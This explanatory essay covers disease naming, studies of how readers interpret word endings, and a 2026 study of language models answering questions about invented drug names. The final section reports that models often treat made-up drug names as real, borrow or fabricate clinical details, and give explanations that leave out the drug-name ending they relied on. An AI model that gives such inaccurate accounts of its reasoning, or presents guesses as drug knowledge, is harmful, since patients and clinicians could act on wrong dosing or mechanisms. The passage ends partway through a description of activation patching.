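The name *monkeypox* also comes from where somebody first noticed the disease. Scientists discovered the virus in 1958 in monkeys at a Danish laboratory. When doctors identified the first human case in 1970, in a young boy in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, researchers reasonably asked whether he had been in contact with monkeys. But NPR's *In 2022, the name 'monkeypox' was nixed* (2025) explains that scientists now believe people catch the virus from squirrels and other small forest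 mammals, and then pass it to each other through close contact. *Cowpox* is misleading in the same way, since that virus lives mainly in wild rodents.

The name "monkeypox" did more harm when the disease spread to over 100 countries in 2022. Boghuma Titanji, a Black doctor who posted medical information about the outbreak, told NPR that she received messages likening her to a monkey. In Brazil people attacked monkeys, and *What's in a name: The impact of monkeypox nomenclature* argued that a new name might discourage further attacks. On 28 November WHO (2022) recommended *mpox*, with both names acceptable during a one-year transition. The virus kept its old name because a different committee names viruses. By late August 2025 the US government had gone back to calling the disease "monkeypox", without explaining why.

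### WHO's advice on naming diseases

In May 2015, after consulting the OIE and FAO, WHO published *best practices for the naming of new human infectious diseases*. The guidance advises against using places, people's names, animals, foods, occupations or groups of people in disease names, and against frightening words such as *fatal*. It recommends general terms for the symptoms, such as *respiratory disease*, and more specific terms, such as *severe*, *juvenile* or *winter*, once there is solid information about severity, who falls ill or season. The name should be short, and may include the microbe that causes the disease if it is known.

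WHO cannot enforce its naming guidance, which applies only to new diseases that have no common name yet. Ebola is still named after a river and Marburg after a German city. Daniel Bausch, an infectious disease specialist, told NPR that there was little interest in changing such names because it would cause confusion. Botanists keep the name *Scilla peruviana* for much the same reason.

One objection is that names chosen this way are dull and hard to remember. A 2015 New England Journal of Medicine blog post, *WHO Guidelines on Naming Diseases Are Well-Meaning, Sensible — But Kind of Boring*, makes the complaint in its title. Sandman and Lanard had objected more strongly in 2009. They thought the public could easily learn the difference between bird flu and swine flu but would struggle to tell H5N1 from H1N1. They also thought a scientific agency would lose people's trust if it dropped a scientifically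 correct name under political pressure.

The complaint about memory looks weaker since 2020. WHO formed *COVID-19* from "coronavirus disease" and the year 2019, and hardly anyone has trouble remembering it. Readers can't tell from the name where the virus came from, but few patients need to know that. Symptoms and severity, which WHO allows in a name, are more useful to them. The objection about trust is harder to answer in a case like swine flu, where officials withdrew a true name that people were already using. It hardly applies when a disease is new and an agency can explain its origin in a sentence instead of putting it in the name.

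However, descriptions of symptoms can go out of date. China's official name for COVID-19 was "novel coronavirus pneumonia", which fitted the first patients. After the milder Omicron variant took over, far fewer patients had pneumonia, and in December 2022 the government replaced "pneumonia" with "infection". Only names with no descriptive content avoid this risk, like the four-letter suffixes the FDA gives to biological drugs.

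*Improving Influenza Nomenclature Based on Transmission Dynamics* suggests instead naming flu viruses for how they spread, as in "avian-to-human flu". Readers in 2009 would have found this much more useful than "swine". But people need a name in the first week of an outbreak, when scientists may not yet know how the virus spreads. A virus that started to pass easily between people would also need a new name after people had learned the old one.

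### Experiments on disease names

WHO based its case for the guidance on events such as the culls. In the announcement, it quoted Fukuda as saying that disease names "really do matter" to the people affected. Several researchers have since tested whether a disease's name alone changes what people think.

*Effects of Influenza Strain Label on Worry and Behavioral Intentions* (Scherer, Knaus and colleagues, 2017) describes the largest experiment. More than 16,000 adults in the United States and ten European countries read a mock news article about a flu pandemic in their own country. Each version called the disease either "horse flu", "H11N3 influenza" or "Yarraman flu". *Yarraman* is an Australian Aboriginal word for horse, so two of the names had the same meaning, but few readers could have known it. Participants then rated their worry and their intention to get vaccinated on scales from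 1 to 7.

| Name in the article | Worry | Intention to get vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Yarraman flu | 3.86 | 4.67 |
| H11N3 influenza | 3.83 | 4.66 |
| Horse flu | 3.74 | 4.54 |

The animal name made people slightly less worried. The researchers suggest some readers may have thought they could catch horse flu only from a horse, but did not ask them about this. If so, these readers made the same faulty inference as people who avoided pork in 2009, but it reassured them because they had no horses. An unfamiliar word like *Yarraman* may also worry people partly because it is hard to pronounce.

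The differences are tiny, about one-sixteenth of a standard deviation or less, and only a very large sample could have revealed them. But readers also learned from the article how the disease spread and how severe it was, so the name should have had little further effect. A name in a headline read without the article might have a larger effect. The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone would avoid horses or want them killed, so it can't show whether animal names lead to culls.

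Masters-Waage, Jha and Reb (2020), in *COVID-19, Coronavirus, Wuhan Virus, or China Virus?*, tested whether place names cause the stigma that WHO fears. In April 2020 they gave 504 people in the United States, Canada and India an article that used one of the first three names in the title. In August they repeated the study with 412 people in the United States and India, adding "China Virus". The name made no detectable difference to prejudice against Chinese people. In both studies the data were about 20 times as likely if the name had no effect as under the alternative they tested. They also found no overall effect on anxiety, perceived risk or beliefs about the virus, except that Indian participants' estimates in August of how many infected people would die varied with the name.

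These results are good evidence against a large immediate effect. But with between 97 and 177 people per name, the studies were too small to detect an effect as small as the one Scherer and colleagues found. By April 2020 most participants must also have heard several of the names many times, so one more article was unlikely to change their view of Chinese people. An average can also miss the kind of harm Titanji described, because a few hostile people can fill someone's inbox with insults based on the name even if it leaves everyone else's attitudes unchanged.

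*Does the name of a disease matter?* (Han and Gu, 2025) examined China's renaming of COVID-19 from "pneumonia" to "infection", using 744 responses to a survey conducted in China in January 2023. When asked to compare the two names, about 65% of participants said the old one sounded more serious or frightening. But each participant had also rated the disease itself under just one of the names, and the average ratings for its impact on health were almost identical, at 4.20 and 4.21 out of 7. People who had been very ill with COVID-19 rated it as more severe under the old name, unless they knew someone who had been in hospital with it, while those with the mildest illness leaned the other way. This complicated pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

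Experiments on other conditions have also found little effect from names. Thomas, Spence and colleagues (2020), in *A randomised on-line survey exploring how health condition labels affect behavioural intentions*, gave people either a label such as "pre-diabetes" or a description of the condition, and found no significant difference in whether they intended to have further tests. Tranulis, Lecomte and colleagues (2013), in *Changing the Name of Schizophrenia*, found no significant difference in stigma among 161 students when "salience syndrome" replaced "schizophrenia". Masters-Waage and colleagues cite studies in which a name mattered, including one on renaming gout, but suspect that journals publish such findings more readily than null results.

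## How people guess the meaning of unfamiliar words

Readers learn what endings such as *-er* and *-ful* mean from words they already know, and then use them to understand new ones. Dawson, Rastle and Ricketts (2021), in *Bridging form and meaning*, cite an estimate that the average 20-year-old speaker of American English knows about 71,400 words, but only about 11,100 if related forms such as *accept*, *acceptable* and *unacceptable* count as one. They also cite a 1993 study by Anglin, in which children worked out the meaning of 56% of complex words from their parts at age 6, and 65% at age 10.

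No rule restricts endings like *-er* and *-y* to words where they have their usual meaning. A *seller* is someone who sells, but Solaja and Crepaldi point out in *The role of morphology in novel word learning* (2024) that *corner* does not mean someone who corns and *irony* does not mean made of iron.

### Learning an invented ending

Psychologists study how people learn the meaning of word endings by teaching them invented ones. *Learning about the nule in sleepnule*, a conference poster by Tamminen, Merkx and colleagues, describes an experiment with 70 people and 64 invented words. The words were made from eight new endings, each added to eight familiar stems. Each ending had one meaning (a person, a tool, a cost or a place), but nobody told the participants what it was. The ending *-nule*, for example, meant a person, so a *sleepnule* was someone who takes part in sleep research and a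 *chopnule* was the cook who chops the vegetables.

Half of the participants took the tests immediately, and the other half took them a week later. When they had to choose between two definitions for a word they had never seen, such as *talknule*, the first group was right 87% of the time and the second group 81%. So participants could work out the meaning of an ending even when tested immediately, as long as they had time to think.

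In another test, participants repeated words aloud as fast as they could. They repeated *sleepnule* faster than a similar word with an untrained ending, both right after training and a week later. With a new stem, as in *talknule*, the trained ending helped only after a week. The researchers think that people at first remember separate words, and that the brain later merges these memories into knowledge of *-nule* itself, particularly during sleep.

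Three more experiments, with 24 people each, tested when this fast knowledge develops. Participants read aloud a new word with a trained ending after a sentence that did or did not suit the ending's meaning. If they read the word faster after a suitable sentence, they had evidently processed the ending without reasoning about it. They also judged whether each sentence made sense.

| Condition | Faster after a suitable sentence? | Correct judgements |
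|---|---|---|
| Tested immediately | no | 86% |
| Tested after a week | yes | 86% |
| Ending learned on two stems | no | 67% |
| Ending learned on eight stems | yes | 70% |
| Ending with two meanings | no | 60% |
| Ending with one meaning | yes | 75% |

Each "no" is weak evidence by itself, because groups this small (12 people in each of the first two rows) could easily fail to show a real effect. But *From specific examples to general knowledge in language learning* (Tamminen, Davis and Rastle, 2015) reports the same pattern from five experiments. It also reports that a second meaning interfered less if people had time to absorb the first before encountering the second. Slow, deliberate reasoning worked largely regardless of these conditions.

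Sometimes people don't generalise an ending. In *Does Sleep Improve Your Grammar*, participants learned an invented language in which the names of female characters followed the word *tib* and ended in *-esh* or *-eem*, while those of male characters followed a different word and ended in *-ool* or *-aff*. Two hours later they could apply the rule about *tib* to new names, but not the rule about the endings, and a nap made no difference. Perhaps *tib* was so easy to notice that participants didn't need the endings. In an earlier experiment by Havas and colleagues, which Solaja and Crepaldi describe, Finnish and Spanish speakers learned a single ending for each sex and applied it to new words straight away.

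Readers also have to recognise a prefix or ending before they can learn from it. *Morphology in children's books, and what it means for learning* gives the examples of *amnesia* and *atom*, which share a Greek prefix meaning "not" or "without". English has no words *mnesia* or *tom* to compare them with, so a child could read both many times without learning what the prefix means.

### Familiar endings on new words

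Outside the laboratory, adults more often meet a familiar ending on an unfamiliar stem. Dawson and colleagues taught 18 invented words of this kind, ending in *-ist*, *-ise* or *-ful*, to 78 adolescents, half aged 12 to 13 and half aged 16 to 19. Some participants learned that a *clantist* is "a person who investigates crop circles", which suits the ending, and others learned that *clantist* means "to ruin the taste of something", which doesn't. Each participant learned nine words with a suitable definition and nine with an unsuitable one, in two sessions a week apart.

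At the end, participants heard each definition and had to say the word. Their answers were closer to the right word when the definition suited the word's ending, by about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. They still got fewer than 30% of these words exactly right. The benefit was about the same in both age groups. Whether the definition suited the ending made no detectable difference to how well participants repeated or spelled the words, or to how readily they mistook them for real English words.

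Some of the benefit may come from sensible guessing during the test rather than better memory, because answers that were close earned partial credit. Someone who had completely forgotten *clantist* could still infer from "a person who" that the word probably ended in *-ist*. With the other definition, the same inference would produce a wrong ending.

Solaja and Crepaldi avoided this problem by testing whether people learn what the stem means. They had 85 Italian adults read 18 invented words, each in ten different sentences, while a camera tracked their eyes. A third of the words had a real Italian suffix. For example, a *cribotista* was someone who builds underground shelters, with an ending that works like the English *-ist*. The other words ended in meaningless letter sequences that were either common or rare at the end of Italian words.

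Unfamiliar words were easier to read and remember when they had a real suffix. Participants spent less time looking at these words and later recognised 88% of them, compared with 80% and 79% of words with the other two kinds of ending. Common meaningless endings helped no more than rare ones, so the benefit seems to come from the suffix's meaning rather than its familiar spelling.

Participants could guess what a stem meant whether or not they had learned it in a word with a suffix. People who had learned *rugobenza*, the ability to take a scolding calmly, later saw *rugobare* and had to choose its meaning from four definitions. Across all the words, they were right 74% of the time if the original word had a suffix and 76% if it had a meaningless ending, where chance was 25%. They found it harder to judge whether a sentence containing the new word made sense, and got 64% right where chance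 was 50%.

The researchers conclude that people generally expect words that look alike to have related meanings, whether or not they can split the words into proper parts. This was reasonable in the experiment, since two words seldom share five or six unusual letters by accident. A reviewer suggested that the suffixed words may have encouraged participants to split the others. With real words, a reader who has the same expectation may wrongly connect *irony* with *iron*.

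### Deceptive transparency

In *A factor of difficulty in vocabulary learning: deceptive transparency* (AILA Review), the applied linguist Batia Laufer described words whose parts seem to show what they mean but mislead the reader. Learners of English took *outline* to mean "out of line", *nevertheless* to mean "never less" and *discourse* to mean "without direction". Others thought that *shortcomings* were short visits and that something *infallible* cannot fall.

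These learners split the words much as a linguist might, and assumed that the meaning of the whole is the sum of its parts, though Saussure had warned that it never quite is. The same method gives the right answer for *unacceptable*, but readers cannot tell from the form of *shortcomings* that it will fail there.

Laufer found that learners made more mistakes with deceptive words than with other unfamiliar words, and were less often aware that they didn't know them. These mistakes are hard to correct because readers who think they know a word have little reason to check it against the rest of the sentence or a dictionary. They may even reinterpret the rest of the sentence to fit the mistake.

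People can also misinterpret a word because it resembles a different one. In her doctoral thesis, *Vocabulary Acquisition in a Second Language*, Laufer-Dvorkin (1985) called such pairs "synforms" and investigated how often learners confuse them. *Industrious* and *industrial* are a typical pair. A learner who knows only *industrial* may conclude that an industrious student works in a factory.

### Checking a guess against the sentence

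Guessing unfamiliar words from context is difficult, although teachers often advise learners to do it. In *Lexical Guessing in Context in EFL Reading Comprehension*, Bensoussan and Laufer (1984) asked 60 first-year university students in Israel to translate 70 English words, first from a list and then with a text that contained them. The context improved only 13% of the answers and helped with only 24% of the words. Stronger students were no better at using it than weaker ones. Many students seemed to stick to what they already thought a word meant.

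Hossein Nassaji (2003) asked 21 learners of English to think aloud while they guessed unfamiliar words in a text. About a quarter of their guesses were right, and more than half were wrong. Guesses tended to be better when learners checked them against the text or asked themselves whether the guesses made sense. Among the 11 Chinese learners in Hu and Nassaji (2014), the successful guessers also did more to evaluate and monitor their guesses than the less successful ones. Checking plausibly helps, but these small studies can't show that it causes success, because people who understand more of a text also have more to check against.

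A learner who reads "The engineers spent a year correcting the bridge's shortcomings" might split *shortcomings* into *short* and *comings* and guess that it means short visits. Splitting the word is a sensible way to begin, but keeping the guess after reading the sentence would be a mistake. Nobody can correct a bridge's short visits, so a learner who tries that meaning in the sentence will notice that it doesn't fit. "The committee discussed the shortcomings" helps much less, because a committee could discuss short visits.

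A learner may therefore need to meet a word several times. Elgort (2017), in *Incorrect inferences and contextual word learning in English as a second language*, notes that even native speakers may need three or four encounters in helpful sentences to learn a word's meaning, and that people reading in a second language may need more. Solaja and Crepaldi gave participants in their experiment ten sentences for each word, all written to convey its meaning, which is far more help than most readers get.

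### Sorting things and telling them apart

Word parts are useful, but languages don't use them as consistently as they could. For instance, all fruits could have names with the same ending. Monaghan, Christiansen and Fitneva (2011), in *The Arbitrariness of the Sign*, explain this as a trade-off: similar names for similar things help people sort the things into categories, but make it harder to remember which name belongs to which thing.

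They tested this with computer simulations and with people who learned small invented vocabularies for objects and actions. In the systematic vocabularies, the names of objects contained one type of consonant and the names of actions another. In the arbitrary ones, the sounds gave no clue to the category. Learners found it easier to sort words into objects and actions with a systematic vocabulary. But they found it easier to learn each word's meaning with an arbitrary one, provided that another word in the sentence indicated the category. The word's sound didn't have to indicate the category too, so all of it could help distinguish the word from others.

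A word can serve both purposes if one part is systematic and the other is not. Monaghan and colleagues found that vocabularies built this way worked well, and that English and French words similarly have more distinctive beginnings and more systematic endings. Generic drug names such as *landiolol* usually have the same structure, though pharmacists still confuse some of them.

Shared letters quickly make names easy to confuse. If four-letter names alternate between 20 consonants and 5 vowels, there are 20 × 5 × 20 × 5 = 10,000 possible names. If 50 plants receive these names at random, each plant will have on average only about 0.2 others whose names differ from its own by a single letter. If all plant names must begin with the same two letters, only 100 names are possible, and the average rises to about 11.

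The English clergyman John Wilkins designed a language in which a word's spelling showed its meaning. In *An Essay towards a Real Character, and a Philosophical Language* (1668), he sorted everything he could think of into 40 main classes and gave each class two letters. He then added a consonant for the subdivision and a vowel for the particular thing. For example, *de* means an element, *deb* means fire, and *debα* means a flame. Anyone who had memorised his tables could deduce what a new word meant, much as a chemist can decode a systematic name.

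According to Umberto Eco's *The Search for the Perfect Language* (1993), Wilkins made a slip in his own language, writing *gαde* (barley) where he apparently meant *gαpe* (tulip). In English, getting one letter of *tulip* wrong usually produces something like *tulep*, which readers can see is a mistake, but Wilkins's slip produced another real word. The rest of the sentence may not reveal the mistake either, because barley and tulips are both plants and many sentences make sense with either. Giving similar things similar names therefore weakens the check against context that catches a misreading of *shortcomings*.

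Wilkins also built the science of his time into the words of his language. He classed the whale as a fish, so its name marked it as a fish. To correct the mistake, speakers would have had to change the word, as biologists do when they move a species to another genus. English speakers could keep using the word *whale* after learning that whales are mammals.

### Names that are hard to pronounce

People also draw conclusions from features of a name that have no meaning. Hyunjin Song and Norbert Schwarz (2009), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, showed students ten invented names and told them these were food additives. Five were fairly easy to pronounce, such as *Magnalroxate*, and five were hard, such as *Hnegripitrom*. The students rated the additives with hard names as more harmful. In another experiment, students expected amusement park rides with hard names to be more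 likely to make them sick, but also more exciting.

Song and Schwarz explain that a name that is easy to read feels familiar, and that people tend to regard familiar things as safe. Familiarity can be a sensible clue, since a food that people have eaten for years without trouble probably isn't very poisonous. But a name that is easy to pronounce is a poor substitute for actual familiarity. *Ricin* is easy to say but names a deadly poison, while *cyanocobalamin* is vitamin B12. No naming rule requires dangerous substances to have difficult names, and there is little reason to think they generally do.

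Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. Dohle and Siegrist (2014) found it with names of medicines. People thought that drugs with complicated names were more hazardous and were less willing to buy them. But Bahník and Vranka (2017), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky*, replicated the effect only with the original names of additives, not with new sets of names.

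With only five names of each type, something else about the original names could have caused the difference. *Hnegripitrom*, for instance, may look more like the name of a poison than *Magnalroxate* does. Testing more students wouldn't solve this problem, because they would all see the same ten names, so the researchers need to vary the names too. Until somebody identifies which names produce the effect, it is also doubtful whether difficulty of pronunciation explains why *Yarraman flu* worried readers slightly more than *horse flu*.

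## Language models and invented drug names

Psychologists who study word endings often attach an invented ending, such as *-nule*, to familiar words. Researchers who test language models on drug names instead keep a real ending and invent the rest of the name. The most detailed study of this kind is *What's in a Name?*, which Kaijie Mo of the University of Texas at Austin and eight colleagues published in June 2026. They wanted to know when a model's answer about a drug comes from the ending of its name and when from knowledge of that particular drug.

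They use "affix" for what WHO calls the stem, such as *-cillin* in *ampicillin*, and "stem" for the distinctive part, *ampi-*. Here *stem* keeps WHO's meaning.

### Real, invented and nonsense names

The American Medical Association's list contains 655 stems, each with a definition and an example. Mo and colleagues dropped two examples with irregular names and put together a set of three names for each of the others: the real drug, such as *ampicillin*; an invented name with the real stem, such as *dimicillin*; and a nonsense name with neither part of the real one, such as *dimiglimto*. They searched Google for every invented name and checked that none of the first ten results listed it as a medicine.

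They then asked models two kinds of question. In the multiple-choice version, the model answered "What is dimicillin?" by choosing from four options in random order: the definition that fits the stem, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In the open version, the model had to say whether the drug was effective and appropriate for a condition that the real drug treats. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether each answer treated the drug as real, and agreed with human judges on 92.3% of 300 answers.

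The ten models included Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The other six, with between four and seven billion parameters each, were Qwen2.5, two versions of OLMo 3, and three models tuned for medicine: MedGemma 1.5, HuatuoGPT-o1 and Meditron3. Developers have since released much stronger models.

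### How the models answered

The models did well on real names. With invented names, they shifted towards the definition that fits the stem, and in the open version they treated these drugs as real more often than drugs with nonsense names. Since *dimicillin* and *dimiglimto* differ only in their endings, the stem must have caused the difference.

In the multiple-choice task, the effect was stronger in the larger models. This is to be expected if reading stems is a skill, since a model must learn what *-cillin* means before it can infer anything from it. In the open task, Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT-o1 stood out because they often accepted real, invented and nonsense names alike, so the stem had little effect on their answers.

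In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), Kim, Jeong and colleagues reported a similar weakness in medical models more generally. The median share of answers free of made-up or false content was 76.6% for seven general-purpose models and 51.3% for four medical ones. That comparison is hard to interpret because the general-purpose group included large models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The result for Meditron3 is more informative because its developers built it by training Qwen2.5 further on medical material, and the same test included Qwen2.5. Perhaps a model whose extra training contains few invented medical terms learns to treat every unfamiliar word as a real one.

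The effect remained when Mo and colleagues asked only "What is dimicillin?", without answer options or any mention of a disease, and when they attached stems to everyday words, as in *tablecillin*. Asking models to think through the evidence before answering made them more cautious about invented names, but also slightly more likely to reject real ones.

It is less clear how consistent the effect is across stems. The researchers tested OLMo and Qwen on each stem with ten invented beginnings. They write in the main text that few stems produced the effect reliably, but in an appendix that stable cases were widespread. In both places, they report that the strongest stems included those for drugs that block a specific enzyme, such as *-parib*.

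### Measuring what each part contributes

Real drugs are harder to study than invented ones. When a model correctly says that ampicillin is an antibiotic, it may know the drug, or it may have read the ending. To separate these, Mo and colleagues replaced the stem, the distinctive part or both with nonsense, and recorded how much probability the model gave to the right answer each time. These figures, made up for illustration, show the method:

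| Name | Real parts | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| ampicillin | both | 0.90 |
| dimicillin | stem only | 0.70 |
| ampiglimto | distinctive part only | 0.25 |
| dimiglimto | neither | 0.20 |

The difference between the first and last rows, 0.70, is the total effect of having a real name instead of nonsense. Call the four probabilities $p_{\text{both}}$, $p_{\text{stem}}$, $p_{\text{dist}}$ and $p_{\text{none}}$. The researchers divide the total effect into three scores:

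$$\text{stem score} = \frac{p_{\text{stem}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{both}} - p_{\text{none}}} = \frac{0.50}{0.70} \approx 0.71$$

$$\text{distinctive-part score} = \frac{p_{\text{dist}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{both}} - p_{\text{none}}} = \frac{0.05}{0.70} \approx 0.07$$

$$\text{whole-name score} = \frac{p_{\text{both}} - p_{\text{stem}} - p_{\text{dist}} + p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{both}} - p_{\text{none}}} = \frac{0.15}{0.70} \approx 0.21$$

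The whole-name score, which the researchers call "holistic", measures the model's gain that occurs only when both real parts appear together. The three numerators add up to the total effect, so the scores sum to one (0.99 here because of rounding). A score can be negative or greater than one, for instance if the model's confidence is higher for the invented name than for the real one.

The researchers repeated this with ten sets of nonsense parts for each drug and averaged the scores. They called a drug "stem-driven" if its stem score was the highest by at least 0.1, and labeled drugs by the other two scores in the same way. If no score led by that much, the drug was "mixed". They put a drug in a "no signal" group if its total effect was not reliably above 0.1, meaning that the average minus one standard deviation was 0.1 or less.

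### What a high stem score means

A high stem score shows that the stem is enough to produce the answer, but the model may still have other information about the drug. A doctor who has prescribed ampicillin for years might give the right definition a probability of 0.99. Shown *dimicillin*, she assumes it is a penicillin she hasn't come across and gives the same definition 0.85. She gives it 0.05 for each of the two names without *-cillin*. Her stem score is 0.80 divided by 0.94, or about 0.85, and her whole-name score is about 0.15. The method would classify ampicillin as stem-driven for her, although she knows the drug very well. Her knowledge adds little to her probability because the stem alone already makes her fairly confident of the right definition.

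The "no signal" label is also easy to misread. A drug whose real name raises the probability by 0.30 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25, falls into this group even though the model clearly responds to the name. The total effect can also be small because a model treats nonsense names as real, rather than because it fails to recognise the drug. On the open questions, 474 of the 653 drugs fell into this group for Meditron3, yet it treated the drug as real in 83.3% of its answers about them.

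### Class questions and open questions

The method requires access to a model's probabilities, so the researchers applied it only to three models of about seven billion parameters. For real drugs, the table shows how often each model assigned the highest probability to the right definition on class questions, and how often it treated the drug as real in its written answers to open questions.

| Model | Group | Class question: drugs | Class question: right | Open question: drugs | Open question: treated as real |
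|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Whole-name | 115 | 88.2% | 172 | 69.8% |
| OLMo | Stem-driven | 120 | 86.6% | 80 | 58.8% |
| OLMo | No signal | 384 | 23.8% | 334 | 47.6% |
| Qwen | Whole-name | 157 | 93.2% | 187 | 85.0% |
| Qwen | Stem-driven | 206 | 92.8% | 110 | 81.7% |
| Qwen | No signal | 250 | 21.0% | 258 | 62.4% |
| Meditron3 | Whole-name | 152 | 93.9% | 97 | 99.0% |
| Meditron3 | Stem-driven | 204 | 91.6% | 39 | 82.1% |
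| Meditron3 | No signal | 242 | 37.6% | 474 | 83.3% |

OLMo answered class questions almost as accurately for stem-driven drugs as for whole-name drugs. Readers of WHO's stem book would expect this, since class is the one property the stem indicates. The results were also close (74.2% and 76.3%) when OLMo wrote out its answers instead of having its probabilities read off.

The gap is wider on open questions. For OLMo it is 11 percentage points, but with only 80 drugs in one group and 172 in the other, it could still be due to chance. It is more believable because all three models show a gap in the same direction. An answer counted in the drug's favour if it treated the drug as real, even if every other sentence was wrong, so these figures do not measure medical accuracy.

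The comparison with the "no signal" group is partly circular, because the researchers sorted the drugs using the same probabilities they used to calculate accuracy on class questions. A drug could enter the stem-driven or whole-name group only if its real name received clearly more probability than nonsense did, which nearly guarantees a decent score. Drugs that the model got wrong mostly ended up in the "no signal" group, so its low accuracy mostly reflects how the researchers defined it. The comparison between stem-driven and whole-name drugs is less circular, because both groups had to meet the same condition.

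### Rare drugs

OLMo's developers have published its training text, so the researchers could count how often each drug name appears in it. Of the 653 names, 37 never appear and 28 appear at least a million times. On questions about a drug's class, the model relied more on the stem when the drug's name was rarer in the text. The rank correlation between a drug's frequency and its stem score was −0.21, or −0.26 after adjusting for the model's confidence about the real name.

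This pattern is sensible because direct knowledge of a drug makes its ending redundant. But the correlation is weak. Squaring −0.21 gives about 0.04, so frequency explains only about 4% of the variation in rank. On open questions, the researchers found no clear link between a drug's rarity and its stem score, but rarer drugs had higher distinctive-part scores.

### Reasons the models left out

The researchers also asked the three models to explain their multiple-choice answers, using 70 stem-driven drugs and an invented counterpart for each. With real names, the models rarely mentioned the stem. OLMo mentioned it in three of its 56 correct answers, Qwen in three of 51 and Meditron3 in one of 65. Mo and colleagues conclude that the explanations are rationalisations after the fact.

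That conclusion is stronger for invented names, where a model had no other information. Meditron3 chose the fitting definition 42 times and mentioned the ending twice, and Qwen mentioned it in eight of 41 cases. OLMo mentioned it in 12 of 26, which is not rare. With a real drug, a model that leaves out the ending may also be using other information about the drug, like the doctor with ampicillin.

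All three models expressed uncertainty slightly less often about invented drugs than about real ones, although a guess from a name should sound less sure than an answer based on knowledge of the drug. Among the open answers that treated an invented drug as real, 1.8% of Gemini 3's expressed uncertainty, compared with 27.1% of OLMo's and 33.6% of Meditron3's. For real drugs, the figures were 5.0%, 28.3% and 41.9%. The comparison leaves out names that a model rejected outright, which may be the ones it was least sure about. Even so, when a model accepted an invented name, its hedging would not have helped a reader recognize the answer as a guess.

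The scoring had a weakness. The judge was told to count an answer as treating the drug as real if it discussed the name in a medical context, so "The ending suggests a penicillin, but I don't know this drug" might have counted against a model, although it would be an excellent answer. So few of Gemini 3's answers expressed any doubt that this cannot have affected its results much. It could matter more for the other two models.

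### Facts borrowed from other drugs

Annotators tried to trace the claims in 70 answers that treated invented drugs as real. Fifty-five of the answers (79%) included facts about real drugs. Of these, 22 contained only such facts and 33 mixed them with fabricated claims. The other 15 answers contained nothing traceable to a real drug. The model often presented the invented name as another name for an existing drug.

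That is understandable, because people often misspell drug names, either by ear or by hitting a neighbouring key. *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* describes both kinds of error in electronic health records. An unfamiliar name ending in *-cillin* on a patient's chart is far more likely to be a misspelt penicillin than a name invented for an experiment. But a pharmacist who suspected a misspelling would mention it and ask which drug the doctor meant. A model that gives the facts about one penicillin under another name skips that step, which could lead to the wrong dose.

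The count also combines two kinds of borrowing. The stem in *dimicillin* supports a model's guess that the drug kills bacteria, because that is true of the class, but it can't support a dose or a clinical trial citation.

### Antazoline and naphazoline

In the study's best-known example, the researchers asked OLMo whether antazoline, a real drug, is effective for allergic conjunctivitis, an inflammation of the eyes. OLMo replied that antazoline constricts blood vessels, so it may reduce redness but doesn't address the allergy, and recommended antihistamines instead. But antazoline is itself an antihistamine, and OLMo had described naphazoline, which does constrict blood vessels.

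Part of the problem is that WHO defines the stem *-azoline* as covering both antihistamines and local vasoconstrictors (drugs that narrow blood vessels where they are applied) related to antazoline. Someone who knows only the ending can conclude that a drug is one or the other, but not which. Most of the familiar drugs in the group, such as oxymetazoline and xylometazoline in nasal sprays, are vasoconstrictors, so "probably a vasoconstrictor" would be a reasonable guess about an unknown one. That guess is wrong for antazoline, the antihistamine that gave the group its name. OLMo's mistake was to turn such a guess into a confident account of how antazoline works.

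However, the shared ending may not be the whole explanation. Manufacturers sell eye drops that combine antazoline with naphazoline, so texts about one often mention the other. A model could mix up the two drugs for that reason even if their names looked nothing alike.

Antazoline's scores are also peculiar, with a stem score of 2.27 and a whole-name score of −1.52. A stem score above one means that OLMo gave "yes" a higher probability for invented drugs ending in *-azoline* than for antazoline. The researchers use this probability to estimate whether the model treats a drug as real, but the question was whether the drug *works* for a certain condition. OLMo's written answer clearly treats antazoline as real and advises against it. A low probability of "yes" can therefore reflect a medical judgment, right or wrong, rather than doubt about whether the drug exists.

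OLMo's answer about seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, shows the same mixture. OLMo correctly said that the stem *-ciclib* marks drugs that block a family of enzymes involved in cell division. But it named the wrong members of the family and cited trials that resemble those of ribociclib, another drug with the stem. It also gave seliciclib the code name ABT-199, which belongs to venetoclax. Venetoclax is a leukaemia drug whose name has a different ending, so this error can't have come from the stem.

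The researchers contrast these cases with minocycline and zolpidem, two drugs with high whole-name scores that they consider correctly described. But despite zolpidem's high score, OLMo's answer about the sleeping pill made up the name "Zolpimistine" for an extended-release version, whose real brand name is Ambien CR.

### A safety risk?

Mo and colleagues regard reliance on stems as "a subtle but measurable risk to safety", because a model can produce plausible medical advice without knowing the drug, and nothing in the answer reveals this. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, takes a milder view in *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026). It points out that drug-name endings often do indicate a drug's class, so relying on them "isn't necessarily a problem on its own". Ai2 worries about a model using the ending in place of knowledge about the specific drug.

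The results fit Ai2's version better. A model that did not use stems would do worse on real drugs it had rarely encountered, and would be no safer. Almost all the evidence of harm comes from what the models added to the class: the wrong mechanism for antazoline, ribociclib's trials for seliciclib, and the confident tone throughout. A developer could let the model keep using *-cillin* and fix the problem by limiting its answers to the class and labeling them as guesses from the name.

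Ai2 classified 12% to 18% of the drugs as stem-driven for OLMo, depending on the type of question, while OLMo showed little sign of knowing about the particular drug for 51% to 59%. If the larger figure is even roughly right, ignorance is a bigger problem for this model than reliance on endings. But that figure comes from the "no signal" group, and the strict rule for that group probably makes OLMo look more ignorant than it is.

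### Where the model processes the stem

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every *token* (a word or piece of a word). Researchers can locate where a piece of information matters by *activation patching*, which takes three steps:

1. Run the model on a question about *dimicillin* and save its activations.
2. Run it on the same question about *dimiglimto*.
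3. Repeat the second run, but replace one activation with the saved one from the first, and see whether the model becomes more likely to choose the answer that fits *-cillin*.

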